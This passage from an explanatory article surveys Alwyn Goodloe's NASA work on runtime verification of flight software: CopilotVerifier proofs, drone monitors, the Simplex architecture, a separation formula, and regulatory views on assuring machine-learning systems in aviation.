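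Scott and colleagues explain the method with a thermostat. The monitor averages the last five temperature readings. It calls a trigger named "heaton" if the average is below 18 degrees Celsius and "heatoff" if it is above 21. The C program starts with five stored readings of 19.5. At each step, it calculates the average, calls a trigger if necessary, and then replaces the oldest reading with a new one:

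| Step | Stored readings at the start | Average | Trigger | New reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 19.5 | None | 38.2 |
| 2 | 38.2, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 23.2 | heatoff | 5.9 |
| 3 | 38.2, 5.9, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 20.5 | None | Next reading |

The specification and the C program represent the same history differently. The specification treats the readings as an endless stream with a window of five moving along it. The C program has only five slots and an index that marks the oldest reading. After step 1, the reading of 38.2 is last in the specification's window but first in the C program's slots. The two still correspond, because reading the slots from the index onwards, wrapping round at the end, gives the same order as the window.

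CopilotVerifier must show that the two programs always correspond. It does this by establishing a bisimulation, which means that whenever the programs are in matching states, each step of one matches a step of the other, with the same triggers, and leaves them in matching states again. The verifier first checks that the programs match at the start, which for the thermostat takes five proof goals, one for each stored 19.5. It then assumes that they match at an arbitrary moment, with unknown values in place of actual temperatures, and proves that they still match one step later. Together, these results cover a flight of any length. Goodloe and Muñoz had used the same form of argument for the AirSTAR protocols.

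The second part has 44 goals. Ten compare the stored values, thirty check that the program never reads or writes outside its five slots, and four check that both versions call the same triggers with the same temperatures. A solver checks them without help from the user.

The team ran the verifier on the examples in Copilot's test suite and found several bugs in Copilot. One was in signum, a function that gives the sign of a number. For an input of zero, the specification gave 0 but the C code gave 1. Other bugs made the C code access memory it should not have. The developers have since fixed all of them. Copilot already had a tool that generated random specifications and compared the compiled code's output with an interpreter's, but Scott and colleagues think such testing would probably have missed some of the memory errors.

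The verifier sometimes fails to prove code that is correct, because it considers one arbitrary step at a time without the steps that led to it. Suppose a monitor looks up entries in a two-item list using an index that alternates between 1 and 0. The index never goes out of range, but the verifier treats it as an unknown number and cannot rule out, say, 7. The user can declare that the index is always below 2, but the verifier assumes this without proving it, so a wrong declaration could undermine the proof.

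Floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for decimal fractions, causes a similar problem because automatic solvers handle it poorly. By default, the verifier checks only that the specification and the C code apply the same operations in the same order. If the specification divides 150 by 255 at run time but the C compiler does the division in advance, the verifier cannot confirm that the results are equal, and the engineer has to rewrite the specification. This is inconvenient but fairly safe, since the tool is rejecting correct code rather than letting errors through.

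The need to trust the C compiler is a more serious limit. The verifier analyses a lower-level form of the code, which a compiler called Clang produces from the C with optimisation turned off. A bug in Clang could make the proof wrong. Engineers may also use different settings, or another compiler, to build the version that flies, and Scott and colleagues leave it to the engineers to check that this does not change the program's behaviour. They consider the risk small because Clang is well tested and Copilot generates simple C. That seems a fair compromise for a one-year project, but the proof does not cover the final program on the aircraft.

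It also does not show that the specification is right. If 21 degrees is the wrong limit for the thermostat, the verifier will prove that the C code enforces the wrong limit. Copilot's interpreter, simulations and theorem provers can help engineers find such mistakes.

### Monitors on Langley's drones

The 2026 version of the paper adds a case from real flights. The Copilot developers worked with a team at Langley to build a monitoring application for drones. It warned of potentially dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. This was presumably possible because the monitor could detect the missing signal before the drone changed mode.

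To justify flying the monitors, the team supplied the verifier's proof that the C code was correct, tests and measurements showing that the monitors used limited time and memory, and random tests showing that they did not crash. Perez, Goodloe and Dedden confirm in *Runtime Verification of Hard Realtime Systems with Copilot* that Copilot monitors classified as mission support software have flown on NASA flights. Scott and colleagues do not report how often the drone monitors gave warnings or whether they were correct. The flights are therefore good evidence that Copilot can meet NASA's requirements, but weaker evidence that it makes flying safer.

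The team eventually wants to use these proofs in assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. An auditor is unlikely to learn much from thousands of lines of solver formulas, so the verifier can print each proof goal with a description in words. The researchers have also sketched a diagram that connects the goals to the overall claim about the thermostat's code. They still have to find a form that auditors will accept, and Goodloe and colleagues describe educating certification staff as "an ongoing process". Approval for civil aircraft would be a further step, and in 2020 Perez and colleagues had no plans to put Copilot through the FAA's qualification process.

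## Views on assuring autonomous and learning systems

Goodloe argues in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* (2016) that monitoring could make an aircraft safe when engineers can neither prove the software that flies it correct nor fully test it.

Certification relies heavily on predictable behaviour. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has no provisions for a system that is still unpredictable at certification. This is a problem for what Goodloe calls increasingly autonomous systems, which change their behaviour in response to their environment and what they learn from experience.

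### A monitor and a simpler backup

Goodloe's model for protecting such a system is the Simplex architecture, a design from the 1990s. A complex controller flies the aircraft while a monitor checks it against a specification. If the controller violates the specification, the monitor hands control to a simpler backup, which steers the aircraft into a safe state. Engineers then have to verify the monitor and the backup by conventional means, but not the complex controller.

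The complex controller can even be a person. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a simpler automatic system that takes over from the pilot when it has to stop the aircraft from flying into the ground. Its designers don't need to predict what the pilot will do.

This design puts a lot of weight on the monitor. Goodloe lists eleven challenges that engineers must meet before they can trust one, and his team had worked on eight of them:

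| Challenge | The team's work by 2016 |
|---|---|
| Base the specification on requirements and assumptions that experts have validated | Took aircraft separation rules that NASA colleagues had simulated and proved |
| State safety properties precisely in logic | Wrote these rules in Copilot |
| Make sure the monitor can observe all the data it needs | Sampled the aircraft's variables and checked the sampling rate by analysis and experiment |
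| Trace the requirements through to the monitor's code | Added labels and automatic diagrams to the generated code |
| Stop faults in the monitored system from disabling the monitor | Studied how to run monitors in isolated partitions of the aircraft's computer |
| Stop the monitor from harming the monitored system | Relied on sampling and partitions |
| Check that the specification is correct | Proved some of its properties with automatic provers |
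| Check that the code matches the specification | Tested random specifications and proved small pieces of code correct |

Goodloe writes that getting the data often delayed projects and sometimes stopped them altogether. Manufacturers may keep the hardware closed, or the aircraft may lack the right sensor. Avoiding harm was the least settled of these problems. If several monitors detect violations at once, each may start its own response, and responses that are safe separately could conflict. Goodloe wanted a noninterference theorem to rule this out, much like the one he had stated for security tunnels, but the team had no general theory.

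He left three challenges for future work: responding safely to a violation, predicting one early enough to act, and keeping attackers from exploiting the monitor.

### A rule for keeping aircraft apart

Goodloe's running example involves software that replans an aircraft's route during the flight. One such planner uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate routes, so engineers cannot easily predict which route it will choose. The monitor checks each planned manoeuvre against a formula that other NASA researchers had developed:

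s · v ≥ ε × (√(s · s − D²) / D) × det(s, v), and ε × det(s, v) ≤ 0

Here s is the aircraft's position relative to the other aircraft, v is its relative velocity after the manoeuvre, and D is the minimum separation. The value of ε is 1 or −1, depending on which side the aircraft should pass. The product s · v is negative when the two aircraft are getting closer, and det(s, v) = sₓvᵧ − sᵧvₓ shows on which side they will pass.

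Suppose D is 5 nautical miles, s is (13, 0) and ε is 1. The square root is then 12, so the fraction is 12/5, or 2.4. The planner proposes one of two manoeuvres:

| | Manoeuvre A | Manoeuvre B |
|---|---|---|
| Relative velocity, in knots | (−200, −100) | (−300, −100) |
| s · v | −2,600 | −3,900 |
| det(s, v) | −1,300 | −1,300 |
| Right side of the first condition | −3,120 | −3,120 |
| Result | Passes | Fails |
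| Closest approach, in nautical miles | 5.8 | 4.1 |

The aircraft moves sideways at 100 knots in both cases, but in manoeuvre B it closes in too fast for the sideways motion to carry it clear. To get clear from this starting position, its closing speed can be at most 2.4 times its sideways speed.

The rule also rejects a relative velocity of (−200, 100). The closest approach would again be 5.8 miles, but the aircraft would pass on the wrong side for ε = 1, which matters because the other aircraft may be manoeuvring too. Goodloe's team proved that reversing both s and v, which gives the encounter as seen from the other aircraft, doesn't change the result. Two aircraft that use the same ε therefore get the same answer.

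The formula does not depend on how the planner chose the manoeuvre, so the monitor would do the same calculation for a genetic algorithm, a neural network or a person. But the monitor needs accurate data, including the position that the other aircraft broadcasts. If that position is wrong by two miles, the monitor could approve a dangerous manoeuvre. In 2016 the team was still working on how to state its assumptions about the reliability of these broadcasts.

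### Vague rules and difficult responses

Aircraft separation suits this approach unusually well because experts had already turned it into a formula. Goodloe contrasts it with a rule for a self-driving car such as "do not behave erratically", which an adult understands, partly from early childhood learning, but which is very hard to express in logic. "Maintain five meters distance from any object in the vehicle path" is more precise but may not be what the expert meant, since a car that followed it strictly could not pull up behind another at a traffic light.

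Responding safely to a violation may be harder still. An aircraft in flight usually cannot stop, as a robot on the ground often can, and the response has to work from any state in which a violation might occur. Goodloe concedes that in many fields, building a safe response may be as difficult as building the autonomous system. This is the most serious weakness in the argument, because Simplex helps only if the backup is easier to verify than the system it replaces.

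The response must also come in time. Checking planned manoeuvres, as the separation monitor does, gives some warning. An attacker who could make the monitor report a false violation could use the safe response to disrupt the flight.

In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the FAA, the US regulator, also asks why the backup shouldn't be used all the time if it can guarantee safety. One plausible answer is that the backup is safe but does the job badly. For example, it might keep two aircraft apart but make both late. The engineers would have to show that the better performance is worth the added complexity.

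### Monitoring ICAROUS

Goodloe and nine NASA and contractor colleagues tried to make it easier to create monitors for autonomous drones. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo et al., 2020) describes the project, called Monitoring ICAROUS. ICAROUS is NASA software that lets a drone avoid obstacles and other aircraft while flying beyond its operator's sight. The researchers wanted operators to be able to write a safety requirement in FRET's restricted English and automatically get a Copilot monitor that would run inside ICAROUS during flight.

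Their example shows why the restricted English matters. An operator can set ICAROUS to avoid other aircraft by at least 250 feet horizontally and 50 feet vertically. That description could mean that the drone must always keep both distances, but the formal requirement uses "or". A drone 300 feet to one side of another aircraft and 20 feet above it therefore meets the requirement, while one 200 feet to the side and 40 feet above does not.

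The plan was more modest than Simplex because a violation would only alert the operator, who would then have to bring the drone back to a safe state. Operators usually install ICAROUS once and change only its settings between flights, but new monitors would require a new installation each time. The researchers therefore suggested installing general monitors in advance and filling in the distances before each flight.

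Dutle and colleagues described work in progress and reported no flights. The project's most lasting result seems to be Ogma, then a prototype. Two years later, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* (2022), Goodloe wrote that generating monitors from structured English had made runtime verification easier for NASA's working engineers.

### When the only specification is data

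Goodloe later narrowed his claim about what monitors can do. In his 2021 slides *Assurance of Conventional and Machine Learning Systems*, he separates two uses of machine learning. In some cases, engineers could build the system conventionally, but machine learning needs fewer resources or works better. For instance, it might greatly reduce the computing power needed to manage an aircraft's fuel. In other cases, such as recognising objects in camera images, engineers have no effective conventional method.

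Runtime monitoring needs what Goodloe calls an actionable specification, one precise enough to check. Engineers can write one for a collision avoidance system because they already know how to build such systems. For image recognition, the only specification is a large set of examples, and Goodloe considers runtime assurance ineffective there. A monitor can check that an autopilot stays inside a boundary, but not that a classifier has correctly identified a Persian cat. Engineers can sometimes get round this by monitoring the rest of the system, for example by comparing a camera's estimate of the aircraft's position with GPS.

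Other researchers try to prove properties of the neural network directly. Tools such as Reluplex and Marabou turn the network and the desired property into constraints for a solver. Abstract interpretation instead calculates with a simplified set of states that covers everything the real network could do. A successful proof is finished before the flight and covers every input in a chosen range, so it doesn't need a safe response to switch to, as a monitor does. In 2022 Goodloe judged that these methods worked very well on small networks but were hard to scale to larger ones.

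They also need an actionable specification, and he thinks this is the bigger problem. Much of the research concerns one property, adversarial robustness, because it is among the few that researchers know how to specify. A network N is robust at an input x₀ if small changes do not alter its answer:

for every x, if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ, then N(x) = N(x₀)

If x₀ is a picture of a cardinal, the formula requires every picture within distance δ of it to get the same label. It does not require that label to be correct, so a network that labeled every picture a hummingbird would count as robust.

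Engineers can test a neural network with inputs that activate every neuron, but Goodloe considers this easy to achieve and not very meaningful. He is also doubtful about licensing a learning system as if it were a pilot. Licensing often relies on maturity and a long apprenticeship as well as an exam, and researchers don't understand what maturity and apprenticeship contribute well enough to test a machine for it.

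Goodloe advises concentrating on systems that engineers can specify. For the rest, he places the most hope in topological data analysis, which looks for stable geometric features in large data sets. If a network has to conform to those features, they could serve as a specification. He calls this basic research that will take time. Even with an accurate description of the data's shape, engineers still might not know which of the network's answers are safe.

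In their extended paper on CopilotVerifier, Scott and colleagues, including Goodloe, still present runtime verification as a way to address the problem of assuring autonomous systems built with machine learning. The claim seems easier to defend if it is limited to properties that engineers can specify, since all their examples of what to monitor are of that kind.

### Regulators and learning systems

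Aviation regulators largely agree with Goodloe about the problem. Engineers normally trace each part of a program back to a requirement, but the FAA notes that they cannot do this with the thousands of weights in a neural network. It distinguishes "learned AI", which stays fixed once training ends, from "learning AI", which continues to change in service. A fixed network produces the same output each time it receives the same input, and engineers can assess each version before release, even if they cannot predict its output for every new input. For a system that keeps learning, they would have to assess the learning process itself.

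In 2024 the FAA thought agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. It gave lower priority to systems that keep learning, which it expected to stay in early research for more than three years. Meanwhile, it preferred to gain experience from individual projects, starting with less critical ones.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has started with general rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. These cover systems that assist people or work with them and are built with supervised or unsupervised learning, according to the news site Unmanned Airspace. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and to operations with no person present. The consultation closed on 12 August.

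Neither regulator treats a runtime monitor as sufficient on its own. The FAA lists runtime assurance as a research topic and wants evidence that the design of the monitor's model is correct and that the backup controller is safe. In a September 2026 paper for other aviation authorities, EASA suggests asking applicants how they will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. This monitoring is broader and need not involve a backup controller. Industry has moved further on the architecture. The ASTM standard F3269-21 and its predecessor were the first to give certification recommendations for runtime assurance.

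In 2021 Goodloe was a voting member of SAE G-34, a committee writing guidelines for AI in aviation. The committee's joint standard with the European body EUROCAE was still in development in November 2026, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI for mission-critical engineering.

Another route is to argue for safety from three general "Overarching Properties": that the developers intend the right behaviour, that the system carries it out correctly, and that it does no unacceptable harm. In 2021, Goodloe expected this to become an alternative path to approval. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) is a case study that applies this approach to a machine learning system in the most critical category.

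### Independent audits of AI

Goodloe has also co-authored one proposal on AI governance, *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (2021), whose twenty authors were led by Gregory Falco and Ben Shneiderman. They found most existing AI principles too impractical to enforce and proposed outside audits like those of company accounts. Auditors would check that developers had assessed the risks beforehand, kept records for investigating failures, and followed local rules. Insurers, courts and government agencies could push companies to comply.

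Falco and colleagues model these records on aviation's flight recorders. A year later, Goodloe cited their paper and agreed that recorders would help investigators and engineers after an accident, but added that they do little to assure a system beforehand. His other published statements on AI concern safety-critical engineering, and he does not appear to have published views on more general risks from AI.

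### Remote operation

In a 2024 talk, Goodloe and his Langley colleagues Natasha Neogi and Laura Humphrey discussed systems whose operators are too far away to step in physically. They warn in *Challenges in Safe Remote Operations* that NASA's long experience with space probes may not transfer easily to drones. Controllers regularly lose contact with a probe, but it can wait in a quiet mode, and rebooting it is a common fix, whereas a drone may have people underneath it.

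One of their concerns is "criticality creep", in which engineers treat a highly critical function as a less critical one. This can happen when the function's role changes during the system's life. For example, a ground computer might at first only suggest routes to an operator, who checks them. If the drone later follows the routes automatically, an error in that computer could cause a crash, even though its developers never built it to the standard for such a critical function. The three researchers note that there is often a financial incentive to treat functions as less critical, and that designers increasingly propose moving potentially critical functions to the cloud.

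They also criticise the assumption that an operator sends a command and the drone receives and executes it, because radio links and GPS can both fail. When the radio link fails, the drone might have to stay inside a boundary, avoid other aircraft and land at a chosen place without the operator's help. This reverses the roles in Simplex, since autonomy is now the backup for a human operator, and engineers have to assure it to a suitable standard. Even mid-sized drones typically lack redundant systems, and making them fault-tolerant could cost more than remote operation saves.

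Security is often an afterthought outside the military. Goodloe and colleagues say that even fairly unsophisticated attackers can hijack an unsecured drone. The US defence research programme HACMS had shown how to protect drones and cars from many common attacks, but few developers do so, because they lack the skills, the hardware is limited or the cost seems too high. The three add that the instinct is often to invest in "hot topics", such as AI and large language models, which "may not be useful to the operation". In context, this is a complaint about spending priorities, since a language model will not help an operator whose drone has been hijacked.
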